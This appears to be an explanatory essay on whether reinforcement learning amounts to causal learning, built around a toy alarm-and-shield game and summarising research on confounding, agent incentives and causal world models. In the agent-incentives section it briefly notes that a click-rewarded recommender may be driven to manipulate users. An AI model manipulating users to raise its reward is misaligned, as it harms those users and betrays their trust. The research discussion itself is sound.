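Ashton's dog could press the barometer's button any number of times and see what weather followed, yet one of the two programs never learned that pressing was useless. This is odd, because people usually find out what causes what by trying something and watching the result, and an agent that learns by trial and error learns almost entirely this way.

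### The case that it does

Schulte and Poupart argue that an agent learning from its own actions is learning about causes. A reward comes after an action, so it can't have caused the action. If the two are correlated, either the action affects the reward or something earlier affects both. An earlier influence misleads the agent only if it is a confounder, meaning a common cause the agent can't observe. But the agent's program chooses actions from the agent's own observations, perhaps with some random exploration, so the agent has access to everything that influenced its choice.

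This argument depends on a condition called observation-equivalence. The policy that gathers the data and the policy the agent learns must use the same observations, though the policies may differ. An agent meets this condition if it usually follows its best policy and sometimes explores at random, or if it learns from a replay memory of its own past steps. The argument therefore covers both on-policy and off-policy learning, as long as the agent gathers its own data.

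The lemma behind the argument concerns an action A, any outcome Y, and a set of observed variables X that includes every direct cause of A:

P(Y | X, do(A)) = P(Y | X, A)

Observing an action and forcing it give the same answer here. If we see the agent press mute, the press is a clue that the alarm was sounding, and therefore that an attack was coming. A press forced from outside would not be a clue. But someone who already knows that the alarm was sounding doesn't need the clue, so it makes no difference to them whether the agent chose to press or somebody forced it to.

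The agent has to take into account why it acted. Suppose it presses the button to mute 10% of alarms, never presses it in a quiet round, and otherwise waits. It loses 10 points in every round with a press and an average of 1.84 in the others, so the button seems to cause damage. If the agent compares only the rounds in which it heard the alarm, it sees that it lost 10 points whether or not it pressed the button.

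The assumption that an agent has access to its own reasons is less safe for people. Schulte and Poupart discuss Bareinboim's example of a gambler whose drunkenness influences their choices. They reply that a program's interface fixes its possible inputs, so such hidden influences are unlikely in a program that learns from its own play. This seems right for the simple agents discussed here.

### What the lemma guarantees in the game

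At step 1 of the warning-sound game, the agent's choice depends only on the alarm, the step number and random exploration. The lemma therefore applies to the loss at the end of the round:

expected loss given alarm and do(mute) = expected loss given alarm and mute = 10

An agent that learns from full returns estimates this number directly. The one-step learner instead uses the average loss after a quiet screen, which is only 0.24 if the learner mutes 10% of alarms.

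| Situation, with the shield down | Average loss |
|---|---|
| The screen is quiet at step 2, whatever the reason | 0.24 |
| The game's designer disables the alarm in every round | 2 |
| The agent hears an alarm and mutes it | 10 |

When the alarm sounds, the agent can predict what muting will do only from the last number. The one-step learner gets a different answer by combining two facts: muting makes the screen quiet, and quiet screens are usually safe. But the quiet screens that come from muting are not.

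Ashton's result is compatible with the lemma. The program that kept pressing the button had learned from its own walks, so it met Schulte and Poupart's condition. It could correctly estimate that pressing produces a high reading and that going out after a high reading earns points on average, but neither estimate implies that going out after pressing earns points.

Schulte and Poupart also prove that the causal and conditional versions of an action's value are equal. But they define these values for an observation together with a belief state, which is the agent's probability for each possible hidden state, given what it has observed and done so far. A correct belief state separates a muted alarm from an ordinary quiet round, as does remembering the previous observation, but Ashton's program used only its current observation. The theorem also doesn't establish whether a particular learning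 rule will find the right values.

The same requirement appears in the work of Bareinboim and colleagues. Their formula calculates values backward from the end of a task, using the full history of observations and actions. In one of their examples, a patient's first observation is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and treatment succeeds only if the second action is the opposite number. A policy that uses the first observation can always succeed, while one that uses only the current observation succeeds half the time, however well the agent understands the effects of its actions.

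### Learning from other players' records

Observation-equivalence can fail when an agent uses another player's records to judge a policy other than the one that produced them, and that player could see something the records leave out. Schulte and Poupart give three conditions that are each enough to guarantee observation-equivalence: the agent gathers its own data, it evaluates the same policy that produced the data, or both parties can observe everything.

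Schulte and Poupart, in *When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning*, illustrate this case with a made-up story about an ice hockey coach. The coach notices that a rival team scores on 50% of its shots from close to the goal, and tells the home players to shoot whenever they get close. The home players score on only 25% of these shots, and the coach blames them. But the rivals shoot only when they are healthy, and the coach can't tell who is healthy. In the model behind the story, a shot from close range succeeds only if the shooter is healthy and the goalkeeper is not, and each has an even chance of being healthy. A healthy shooter therefore scores half the time, while a player who shoots regardless of health scores a quarter of the time.

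Records can even make the better action look worse. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a clinic where doctors give one treatment to the oldest 20% of patients and another to everyone else. The oldest patients don't recover with either treatment. In one version of their example, the recorded recovery rate is 0% for the first treatment and 37.5% for the second. If everyone received the same treatment, 40% would recover with the first and 30% with the second.

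In the warning-sound game, an agent could learn to mute the alarm because of a similar gap in the records. Suppose, for this example only, that half the players wear armor that absorbs an attack completely. Players know whether they have armor, but the recordings don't show it. When the alarm sounds, players with armor mute it because they dislike the noise, and players without armor raise the shield.

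| Action on hearing the alarm | Who takes it in the recordings | Average loss in the recordings | Average loss if every player took it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mute | Players with armor | 0 | 5 |
| Raise the shield | Players without armor | 3 | 3 |

An agent that learns from these recordings will choose to mute the alarm. If it then plays with a 50% chance of having armor and can't check whether it does, it will lose an average of 5 points per alarm, whereas it would have lost 3 by using the shield.

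The remedies for the one-step learner don't work here. Even if the agent remembers the alarm and the button press and counts the full return of every round, it still gives muting a value of 0 because no recorded player lost points after muting. More recordings of the same kind would only make the agent more confident in that value. Bareinboim and colleagues prove more generally that, for any decision problem with possible confounders, one can construct another that produces the same records but in which the actions have different effects. To choose between the two, the agent needs either an assumption about what causes what or data from its own actions.

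Recording the armor would help only if some players without armor had muted the alarm. The agent could then estimate the loss from muting separately for players with and without armor and weight each estimate by how common the group is, which gives 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5. In these recordings no player without armor ever presses mute, so the agent has no data for estimating that group's loss. The recordings violate what statisticians call positivity, the requirement that each action have some chance of occurring in each recorded situation.

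The agent could also play and press mute at random. It would then press mute equally often with and without armor, and would find an average loss of 5 without ever seeing the armor. According to Bareinboim and colleagues, the statistician Ronald Fisher proposed random assignment in farming experiments to solve the same problem. Farmers tended to use pesticide on their best land, so the treated crops would probably have done better even without it.

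Other people's records are not always misleading. AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, first trained on games between human experts. Schulte and Poupart point out that these records would not mislead the program about the effects of its moves, because Go has no hidden information. Recordings of the original warning-sound game would also be safe to learn from if they included the alarm and the step number, which are the only information the players have. If some players had muted the alarm, the recordings would correctly show a loss of 10.

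### Is the method causal, or only the data?

Gonzalez-Soto and Orihuela Espina (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning is not a Causal problem*, argue that an agent's actions do not by themselves make reinforcement learning causal. They distinguish a real situation from the mathematics used to describe it. People may think of the agent as intervening in its environment, but the standard equations contain only conditional probabilities, which describe what tends to go with what.

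They support this with an analogy from algebra. The whole numbers have one structure under addition and another under multiplication, so a method for solving equations in one may not work in the other. They argue that associations and causes likewise follow different rules, even when they involve the same variables. Causes have an order, while a joint probability can be split up in either direction, as P(X | Y) × P(Y) or as P(Y | X) × P(X).

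The point about order is the weaker part of the argument, because the agent's data include times, which show that its action came before the reward. The stronger part is that the learning rule doesn't check where the data came from. Q-learning would do the same arithmetic on the agent's own rounds as on recordings of players with hidden armor, but only the agent's own rounds would give it the causal effect of muting. Schulte and Poupart's result doesn't conflict with this, because it is about how the agent gathers its data. Whether to call the whole process causal then seems largely a question of terminology.

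Gonzalez-Soto and Orihuela Espina suggest that the standard equations could become causal if P(next state | state, action) were replaced by P(next state | state, do(action)). For an agent that gathers its own data, the lemma makes these two probabilities equal, so the change would have no effect. It wouldn't correct the mistake in the warning-sound game either. If the agent treats each observation as the full state, its value for muting is

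P(quiet | alarm, do(mute)) × value of quiet = 1 × (−0.24) = −0.24

The error is in the value of the quiet screen, which the do-operator leaves alone.

Bareinboim and colleagues agree that an agent faces no unmeasured confounding once it sets its own actions from its own observations, and they prove this in a lemma. They object that the standard model of a decision problem leaves out most of the causal structure. It contains the probability of each next state and the reward for each action, but not the mechanisms that produce them, and it doesn't specify whether those numbers came from watching or from acting. An agent with only this model has no principled way to combine its own experience with other people's records, or to work out which variables in its environment are worth changing. On this view, more data, memory and computing power would not be enough to solve every decision problem.

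Schulte and Poupart accept part of this, but list several uses for a causal model even when an agent gathers its own data. For example, the agent can use the model to identify observations it can safely ignore, or to work out in hindsight what a different action would have led to. Suppose a player with the sound turned off waits and loses 10 points. Before the round, the expected loss from pressing mute was 2. Afterwards, the player can infer that an attack was coming and that muting would have lost 10 in that round. Conditional probabilities alone aren't enough to answer such hindsight questions, even for an agent that learns from its own actions. The practical benefit is less clear, since an agent doesn't know the outcome when it has to choose, but researchers have used hindsight to generate extra training examples.

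### What the agent's actions do and what the alarm does

Developmental psychologists who study how children learn about causes take a position between these two. Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, follow the philosopher James Woodward in describing reinforcement learning as a very narrow form of causal learning. Unlike classical conditioning, it connects interventions with outcomes, but the interventions are normally the agent's own actions and the outcomes are the rewards that follow. The agent also explores its environment only to earn more reward later, whereas causal learning in the usual sense aims to find out how the world works.

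Some researchers suggest that causal understanding starts with a person's own actions, then extends to what other people do, and finally to causes that involve no one. People can understand that the moon causes the tides, even though nobody can move the moon to test this. An agent that learns only the value of its own actions has no place to store a fact like this.

The dispute therefore conflates learning the effects of one's own actions with learning what the alarm does. An agent can know everything about the effects of its actions without knowing anything about what the alarm does. For example, consider two versions of the warning-sound game, both without the mute button. In the original version, the coming attack causes both the alarm and the damage. In the other, the noise attracts the enemy, so there is no damage if the alarm stops before the end of the round.

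| Action on hearing the alarm | Loss if the attack causes the alarm | Loss if the alarm attracts the enemy |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | 10 |
| Raise the shield | 3 | 3 |
| Mute, if a button becomes available | 10 | 0 |

Without the button, both versions produce the same experience, whatever policy the agent follows. The agent can learn the effects of waiting and shielding perfectly and still have no evidence about what the alarm does. This doesn't reduce its reward until somebody adds a button. Pressing mute would then be useless in one version and the best action in the other, and the agent couldn't tell from its stored values which version it was in.

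Schulte and Poupart's notation allows interventions on any variable, including the alarm, but their theorems about learning from experience concern the agent's actions. They say that using an agent's own experience to work out which variables in the environment affect which appears to be a new research topic.

With the button, an agent that has enough memory can answer both questions. It loses 10 points whether it mutes the alarm or waits, which is good evidence that the alarm doesn't cause the damage. But this conclusion depends on what the button does. Yiu and colleagues note that an ideal intervention changes its target directly and has no separate effect on anything further along. If pressing mute also weakened the player's defenses, the agent might lose 10 points even in the version where the noise attracts the enemy, because the weaker defenses could cancel out any benefit from silence.

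A Q-learner doesn't conclude that the alarm sound is harmless. It stores a value of −10 for pressing mute after an alarm, but nothing about the alarm itself. If the game later let it unplug the loudspeaker, it would have to learn the value of unplugging from scratch. Someone who had drawn that conclusion could predict the result without trying it.

Rats may be able to make a prediction of this kind. *Disentangled Representations for Causal Cognition* (Torresan and Baltieri, 2024) describes an experiment in which rats learned that a light came before both a noise and food. The researchers then gave them a lever that made the noise. The rats poked their noses into the food hopper when they heard the noise by itself, but they searched less after making the noise with the lever. One explanation is that they treated their press as the cause of the noise, so they no longer took the noise as a sign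 that the light had been on and food was coming.

The one-step learner misses this distinction when it treats the quiet it has produced as a sign of safety. But Polack and colleagues' rats, described earlier, seemed to avoid a lever because it made a tone that had come before loud clicks. The training may explain the difference. In the lever-and-food experiment, a light came before both the noise and the food, which suggests a common cause. In Polack and colleagues' experiment, the tone came directly before the clicks and could easily have been their cause. The researchers who ran the lever-and-food experiment also cautioned that, although the rats seemed to distinguish a noise they had made from one they had merely heard, this does not establish that they would deliberately change one thing to bring about another.

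## How does causal knowledge let an agent use the sound?

An agent with a causal model of the warning-sound game can work out how silencing the alarm would affect the damage, even if nobody has ever silenced it. A causal model describes which variables cause which others. People often draw it as a graph, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect.

### The game as a causal graph

In the causal diagram of the warning-sound game, arrows run from the coming attack to both the alarm and the damage. The mute button has an arrow to the sound at step 2, and the shield has an arrow to the damage. No arrow runs from the sound to the damage. The agent hears the alarm at step 1 before acting, so an arrow runs from that alarm to the agent's choice. The alarm can therefore affect the damage only through that choice.

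*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines the intervention do(X) as replacing the rule that normally produces X with a constant and leaving every other rule alone. The alarm's normal rule is to sound if an attack is coming. Unplugging the loudspeaker before the round replaces that rule with a constant, so the alarm stays silent whether or not an attack is coming.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, give the general formula for such cases. It writes the probability of any combination of events as a product, with one factor for each variable given its direct causes, and then deletes the factor of the variable that someone has set. With a working alarm,

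P(attack and quiet) = P(attack) × P(quiet | attack) = 0.2 × 0 = 0

so P(attack | quiet) is also 0. Unplugging the loudspeaker deletes the second factor:

P(attack | do(quiet)) = P(attack) = 0.2

### What is it worth to hear the alarm, or to control it?

A variable has value of information if the agent could do better by observing it before choosing. Everitt and colleagues ask only whether the best attainable reward would rise, but here we can also calculate the increase. Hearing the alarm cuts the lowest possible average loss from 2.0 to 0.6 points per round, a gain of 1.4.

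A variable has value of control if the agent could do better by choosing the rule that sets it. The new rule may depend only on the variable's usual causes, so the agent could make the alarm constant, reverse it or leave it as it is. The original rule already reveals every attack, so no other rule would help the agent do better, and the alarm's value of control is 0.

Forcing a variable to one fixed outcome is a narrower power than controlling it. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) points out that this narrower power can never be worth more than control. Here its value is negative, because silencing the alarm before the agent decides removes information worth 1.4 points.

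The confused agent reverses these values. It gains nothing from hearing the alarm, since it still loses 2.0 points per round. But once it mutes every alarm, it values muting at −2 and the shield at −3, as though controlling the sound were worth one point each time.

Value of control doesn't depend on whether the agent's actions can affect the variable. Everitt and colleagues therefore add the instrumental control incentive, which exists when the agent's choice affects its reward through the variable. This requires a path of arrows from the choice through the variable to the reward. The shield lies on such a path, but the sound at step 2 doesn't.

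In their example of a program that recommends posts, the posts influence the user's opinions, which in turn influence how often the user clicks. A program rewarded for clicks may therefore have a reason to manipulate the user. It would not be making the mistake in the warning-sound example, because manipulating the user does lead to more clicks.

These incentives describe the best policy, but a program may not learn it. Ashton's dog had nothing to gain from pressing the barometer's button and pressed it anyway. A designer can see from the graph that muting the sound is pointless, but an agent may still do it.

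### What if the alarm is unreliable?

Suppose that the alarm sounds in 90% of attack rounds and, by mistake, in 10% of safe rounds. It then sounds in 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26% of all rounds, and

P(attack | alarm) = 0.18 / 0.26 = 0.69

Raising the shield loses 3 points, while leaving it down loses, on average, 10 times the chance of an attack. The shield is therefore worth raising when that chance is above 0.3. The chance is 0.69 after an alarm and about 0.03 in a quiet round, so the agent should still raise the shield when it hears the alarm and leave it down otherwise. This policy loses an average of 0.98 points per round, of which 0.26 × 3 = 0.78 comes from using the shield and 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 from attacks that the alarm misses.

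| | Perfect alarm | Noisy alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss if the agent can't hear the alarm | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Average loss if it hears the alarm and responds well | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Value of information | 1.40 | 1.02 |
| Value of control | 0 | 0.38 |
| Value of forcing the alarm to be silent | −1.40 | −1.02 |

The noisy alarm has a positive value of control because the agent could gain 0.38 points per round by making it accurate. An agent with a correct causal model might therefore have an incentive to tamper with the alarm, but it would repair the sensor rather than press mute.

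A cue can be quite poor and still be useful. If the alarm still sounded for 90% of attacks, it would help the agent until false alarms occurred in 52.5% of safe rounds. At that point, the chance of an attack after an alarm falls to 0.3, and the agent does just as well by ignoring the sound.

### Silence that the agent made itself

A quiet screen is evidence of safety only if an attack would have made it less likely. Once the agent has pressed mute, the screen is quiet with or without an attack, so the quiet tells it nothing:

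P(attack | quiet, do(mute)) = the chance of an attack before the press

This is 0.2 if the agent pressed the button before hearing anything, 1 if it did so after hearing the perfect alarm, and 0.69 after hearing the noisy one.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, analyze a related error they call self-delusion, in which a program treats its own actions as evidence about the world. In their example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A program learns from records of the expert's choices and their results, but the records don't show what the expert knew.

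In the records, the prize is always in the box that the expert opens. When the program imitates the expert, it picks a box at random and then treats its pick as if the expert had made it. It therefore predicts with probability 1 that the prize is in that box, whichever box it picks, but it is right only half the time.

In the warning-sound game, suppose expert players can see attacks coming and raise the shield in exactly those rounds. A program with the sound turned off learns from their records that players who wait never lose points. If it copies how often they take each action, it raises the shield in a random 20% of rounds and predicts a loss of 0.6 points per round, the same as the experts' loss. Its actual average loss is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2 points per round, which is more than the 2 points it would lose by never using the shield.

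The remedy is to treat the program's own actions as interventions and everything else as ordinary evidence. The program then calculates P(attack | do(wait)) = 0.2 instead of P(attack | wait) = 0. Ortega and colleagues note that this requires knowing the causal structure, because the same records would fit a world in which choosing a box puts the prize there. They also mention a parallel in the brain, where the motor system is thought to send a copy of each command to the senses, which may be why people can't tickle themselves.

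Self-delusion is mainly a danger for programs that learn to predict whole records of behavior, such as language models, and then produce the behavior themselves. It does not arise if the program can observe everything the expert used. Ortega and colleagues also say that standard reinforcement learning already treats the agent's actions as coming from outside the model. The one-step learner with the mute button therefore handles the press correctly. Its problem is instead that it has no record of the press by the next screen.

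### Plans built on an incomplete model

Model-based agents plan with learned predictions, but this doesn't automatically give them a causal model. Predicting every detail of a future screen takes a lot of computation, so many programs use a partial model, which leaves some observations out. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) shows that the omitted observations can act as confounders, even when the agent learns from its own experience.

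In their example, an agent in a forest is equally likely to meet a teddy bear or a grizzly bear. Hugging the teddy earns 1 point, hugging the grizzly loses half a point, and running away earns nothing. The agent can see which bear it has met, and it has mostly hugged teddies and run from grizzlies. But its model predicts the reward only from the planned actions and doesn't take the type of bear as an input.

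The model learns that visiting the forest and hugging earns almost 1 point, because the agent usually hugged only when that was a good idea. An agent that hugged every bear would average 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25 points. If the agent can instead earn 0.6 points by staying at home, it should do so, because even the best behavior in the forest averages only 0.5. But it goes to the forest because the model predicts nearly 1 point there.

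The same thing could happen to an agent that already plays the warning-sound game perfectly. It waits only in quiet rounds, so a model that leaves out the alarm learns that waiting never loses points. Suppose the agent could now give up 0.5 points to sit out a round. This would be slightly better than playing, since even the best policy loses 0.6 points. But the model predicts that the agent can play, wait and lose nothing, so the agent plays.

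The interventional prediction, P(reward | do(visit), do(hug)), gives the correct 0.25 but is still not ideal for planning, because it describes an agent that commits to hugging before it sees the bear. Rezende and colleagues instead give the model one more piece of information, such as the action the agent intended before any random exploration. The intended action reflects what the agent saw and is much simpler to predict than a whole image. The agent must sometimes do something other than what it intended, or the model can't separate the effect of the action from the reason for it.

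With this correction, planning worked in the bear problem, where the agent kept choosing the forest when it planned with the uncorrected model. The correction also led to visibly more reward in a small version of Pac-Man. In a 3D maze that placed food at random on the left or right, the corrected model correctly predicted food about half the time, while the uncorrected one predicted it too often. Rezende and colleagues say that the correction protects only against changes in the agent's policy, so it wouldn't help if someone rewired the alarm.

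### Why not just give the agent a memory?

A model-free agent that remembers one previous observation reduces its average loss to 0.6, and no causal model can improve on that. The objection that causal knowledge is unnecessary is therefore correct for the original game.

The next table shows how two agents differ when the game changes. One keeps its old habit of shielding when the alarm sounds and waiting in quiet rounds. The other has a causal model and knows what has changed. Using the shield still loses either agent 3 points.

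| Change to the perfect alarm | Average loss with the old habit | Average loss with a causal model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| It never sounds | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| It sounds in every round | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| It sounds only in safe rounds | 4.4 | 0.6 |

If the alarm never sounds and raising the shield loses 3 points, an agent with the causal model does no better than one following the old habit. If the shield lost only 1 point, the agent with the causal model would raise it in every round and lose 1.0, while the one following the old habit would still lose 2.0. When the alarm sounds in every round, the agent with the causal model ignores it, since P(attack | do(alarm)) is only 0.2. If someone reverses the wiring, this agent can reverse its response at once.

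The model-free agent can eventually relearn, but only by waiting during alarms, which it does only when it explores. Suppose it learns from full returns with a learning rate of 0.1. After the wiring is reversed, its value for waiting during an alarm starts at −10 and rises only when it tries waiting. It would have to try this 12 times before it valued waiting more than using the shield.

A new mute button creates a similar problem. If the agent gives muting a starting value of 0, it will rate muting above the shield until it has lost 10 points four times. Using the shield in those rounds would have saved 28 points. An agent that knows the button affects only the sound doesn't need to try it.

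Caron, Mavroudis and Hicks (2025), in *Towards Causal Model-Based Policy Optimization*, tested agents on changes of this kind. They describe the task as pulling a lever to open a door, with a light that shows whether the door is open. In the simulation, the door and the light are two numbers, and the reward depends only on the door's number. In training, a model-free agent, a standard model-based agent and an agent that learned a causal graph all scored about 19 points per episode, out of a maximum of about 20.

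The researchers then fixed the light at zero, as if it had broken. The model-free agent's score fell to 17.6 and the standard model-based agent's to 17.0, while the causal agent stayed at 19.1. When the light showed the opposite of the door's state, the model-free agent scored 9.6 and the standard model-based agent 1.3. The model-based agent probably did worse because it had built the false link into its predictions of reward and then trained on those predictions.

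In that task, the causal agent succeeded by ignoring the light, which had no value of information because the agent could see the door directly. In the warning-sound game, the agent can't see the attack. If it ignored every cue that doesn't cause damage, it would ignore the alarm and lose 2.0 points per round instead of 0.6. An agent therefore needs its causal model to work out when to rely on a cue as well as when to ignore one.

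A correct causal graph doesn't always help. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) compares models with and without a causal graph on matched data. The graph made no direct difference when the models could observe the whole environment, but it limited errors when they could observe only part of it or when its layout changed.

The causal agent in the table also knew what had changed. An agent that doesn't know has to infer it. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes a method in which the agent keeps a joint probability distribution over the hidden state and the possible changes to the environment. The method treats these changes as interventions on the causal model.

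For example, suppose the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that the noisy alarm has broken and will never sound again. A working alarm misses 10% of attacks and a broken one misses all of them, so each unannounced attack multiplies the odds of a breakdown by 10. Counting only the attacks as evidence, the probability of a breakdown rises to about 9% after one unannounced attack, 50% after two and 91% after three. With a one-point shield, the agent should start shielding in quiet rounds once this probability passes about 42%, which happens after the second unannounced attack.

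This agent needs memory as well as a causal model. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) makes the general point that if nobody tells an agent which environment it is in, whatever it knows about that environment has to be in its memory. Its causal knowledge of the environment therefore has to be in memory too.

### Does every adaptable agent have a causal model?

A model-free agent might cope with a changed alarm if it had trained on enough versions of the game. Richens and Everitt prove that any agent that copes with a wide enough range of changes must have learned a causal model of its environment, however it was trained. They measure how well an agent copes by its regret, the difference between its average reward and that of the best policy.

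In their theorem, someone changes the environment, tells the agent what has changed and looks at the policy it adopts. The changes are local interventions and random mixtures of them. A local intervention alters a variable without reference to any other, for example by fixing its value or swapping "on" and "off". If the agent adopts the best policy for every such change, its policies together determine the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable that affects the reward.

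The warning-sound game gives an idea of how the proof works. Suppose we want to find out what an agent knows about attacks, and the alarm is unplugged. We tell the agent that we will force an attack in some fraction of rounds and leave the others alone, then slowly raise that fraction. The agent should switch from waiting to shielding when the total chance of an attack reaches 0.3. If it switches when we force attacks in 12.5% of rounds, the natural chance p must satisfy

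0.125 + 0.875 × p = 0.3

which gives p = 0.2. We have learned how often attacks occur just by watching what the agent does.

The same method shows whether the agent treats the alarm as a cause of attacks. We make the alarm sound in every round and repeat the test. If the agent still switches at 12.5%, its behavior fits a game in which the alarm doesn't cause attacks. If the alarm attracted the enemy, an agent that knew this would use the shield from the start, without any forced attacks.

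Real agents make errors, so Richens and Everitt also prove an approximate version. If the agent's regret is small, the model recovered from its policies is nearly correct, though it may lack weak causal links. The model's error grows in proportion to the regret. They also prove the converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model has enough information to find policies with low regret after such changes.

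The theorem has several conditions, which limit what it implies for an ordinary game-playing agent.

- The agent must handle all the local changes, including changes to variables it can't observe. An agent that handles fewer may have learned only part of the causal model.
- The best policy must depend on the environment. If the shield lost more than 10 points, waiting would always be best, and an agent could cope with every change to the alarm without knowing anything about it.
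- The result holds for "almost all" environments, which excludes a few with finely balanced probabilities or rewards.
- The agent's action must not affect the reward by changing something else in the environment. Richens and Everitt call such tasks unmediated.

The warning-sound game can meet the last condition if we treat the shield as part of the action, because muting changes only a sound that has no further effect. Most games can't meet it, because moving a character or opening a door changes what happens later. *Summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the condition "pretty major". Richens and Everitt expected that later work could remove it, because it mostly simplifies the proofs.

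*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) does remove it, and also shows how to apply the result to tasks with several steps and hidden states. A workshop version, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (2025), lists nine assumptions behind the method. These include that the agent responds to every change with the best possible policy, and that whoever applies the method already knows what the agent's action directly affects, and how. In the warning-sound game, they would already have to know what the mute button does to the sound.

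These theorems are consistent with the objection about memory. An agent that has learned only the original game can play it perfectly without a causal model, because it has never had to cope with a changed alarm. The theorems apply to any agent that copes with all the changes, even one described as model-free, because that term describes how the agent learned. They don't guarantee that training will produce such an agent. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data don't determine.

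Adapting to new goals seems to require less causal knowledge than adapting to a changed environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers agents that can pursue many goals in one fixed, fully observed environment. If an agent is competent at goals that consist of a sequence of sub-goals, we can estimate from its choices how likely each action is to lead to each next state. When the true probability is 0.2 and the agent does as well as possible on sequences of up to 33 sub-goals, the estimate is off by at most 0.1. Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes don't need a model of these probabilities.

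Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, extend this result to environments the agent observes only partly, provided it can start again repeatedly. But a model that predicts the next state need not be a full causal model. Richens and colleagues point out that it can give the correct probabilities for two variables that change together without showing which one causes the other. An agent could therefore know exactly how often alarms and attacks coincide, and use that knowledge for any goal its designers set, without knowing whether silencing the alarm would stop an attack.

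## How can an agent find out which cues are causes?

An agent with a causal model can work out that muting the alarm is useless without pressing the button, but it first has to acquire that model. An agent that habitually mutes already has much of the evidence it needs, because it still loses 10 points every time it mutes an alarm. Some methods give an agent better evidence, while others help it better use the evidence it already has.

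### Testing the mute button

In the simplest experiment, the agent tosses a coin whenever the alarm sounds. It mutes the alarm on heads and waits on tails, leaving the shield down in both cases, and then compares its average losses after each action. As before, if the alarm only predicts the attack, the agent loses 10 points whether it mutes or waits, but if the noise attracts the enemy, it loses nothing after muting.

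In the original game, nothing depends on chance once the alarm has sounded, so the agent can find out whether the alarm is a cause by muting one alarm and ignoring another. An alarm sounds in one round in five, so the test takes about ten rounds. The agent loses 10 points instead of 3 each time, or 14 extra points in total. If it already knows what happens when it ignores an alarm, it only needs to mute one and loses 7 extra points.

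An attack follows only 69% of alarms, so a muted round may end safely by luck and the agent needs more trials to test muting. One damaging attack after muting still shows that muting doesn't always work. To test whether muting halves the risk, from 69% to 35%, the agent needs about 29 muted alarms and 29 ignored ones by the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of seeing an effect that isn't there and an 80% chance of detecting one that is). That takes roughly 223 rounds. If muting is useless, the agent loses an average of 6.9 points per trial instead of the 3 it would have lost with the shield, or about 227 extra points over the whole experiment.

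Even trying muting once is worthwhile only if the game will last long enough. Suppose the agent knows what waiting does and thinks there is a 10% chance that muting works. Trying it once loses 7 points with probability 0.9 and saves 3 with probability 0.1, for an expected loss of 6. The expected saving at each later alarm is 0.3 points. The test therefore has a positive expected gain only if more than 20 alarms remain, which takes about 100 rounds.

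A one-step learner would gain nothing from the coin toss, because it never compares the final losses.

### Letting the agent choose its experiments

A designer who already suspects that the alarm doesn't cause the reward can build the coin toss into the program. Volodin and colleagues wanted the agent to find out for itself what to test. Their program fits a simple causal model to recorded play. The model predicts each feature of the game from all the features one step earlier, and the program drops the weak links. It then trains the agent on a new reward meant to expose errors in the model, adds the new rounds to the data, and fits the model again.

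Volodin and colleagues tried three such rewards:

- To test a link, the agent earns points for breaking it. If the model predicts that one feature raises another, the agent tries to make the first high and the second low.
- To test a single feature, the agent earns points for setting it to a chosen value while otherwise changing as little as possible.
- To find errors of any kind, the agent earns points whenever the model predicts badly.

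The tests used a small grid world where a player eats food to stay healthy and collects keys to open chests. In two of the three layouts, the player usually had a key by the time it reached the food, and the display sometimes showed food that wasn't there. The model therefore learned that holding a key improves health. To discover the error, the player had to use up its key on a chest and then eat.

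Agents that played randomly or for the ordinary reward hardly ever learned the correct model in those two layouts. Agents given the experimental rewards learned it more often, and rewarding bad predictions worked best. With the other two rewards, the agent had to pick the right link or feature to test, and it stopped finding good policies as the number of features grew.

In the warning-sound game, the first of these rewards could work very well or fail to test the alarm's role, depending on how the model describes the link between alarm and damage. Suppose the model contains a link by which a quiet screen prevents damage. The agent then earns points for getting a quiet screen and damage together, which it can do only by muting a real alarm with the shield down. Doing so tests whether the alarm itself causes the damage. But if the model describes the same pattern as a link from alarm to damage,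 the agent earns points for an alarm without damage. It can get those by raising the shield, which teaches it about the shield but not whether the alarm causes damage.

Volodin and colleagues show that when two states look identical, the best-fitting model depends on how the agent played. In the warning-sound game, if a model looked back only one step, its estimate of the risk behind a quiet screen would shift with the agent's muting habits, just as the one-step learner's value did. More experiments would only change this estimate, but they could correct the muting agent if the model also took the previous observation as an input.

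Another way to direct exploration is to measure what the agent's actions can affect. In 2021, Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius, in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a measure for a chosen object in a given situation:

influence = average over actions of D(prediction for that action, average prediction)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is 0 if they are the same. If every action leads to the same prediction, the agent has no influence over the object.

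In a simulated task where a robot arm had to pick up an object and place it, the measure scored 0.97 at telling moments when the arm could move the object from moments when it couldn't, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. With influence as its only reward, the arm learned to grasp the object, lift it and hold it in the air within 2,000 attempts. Adding influence as a bonus to the ordinary reward let the arm reach a 60% success rate about four times faster.

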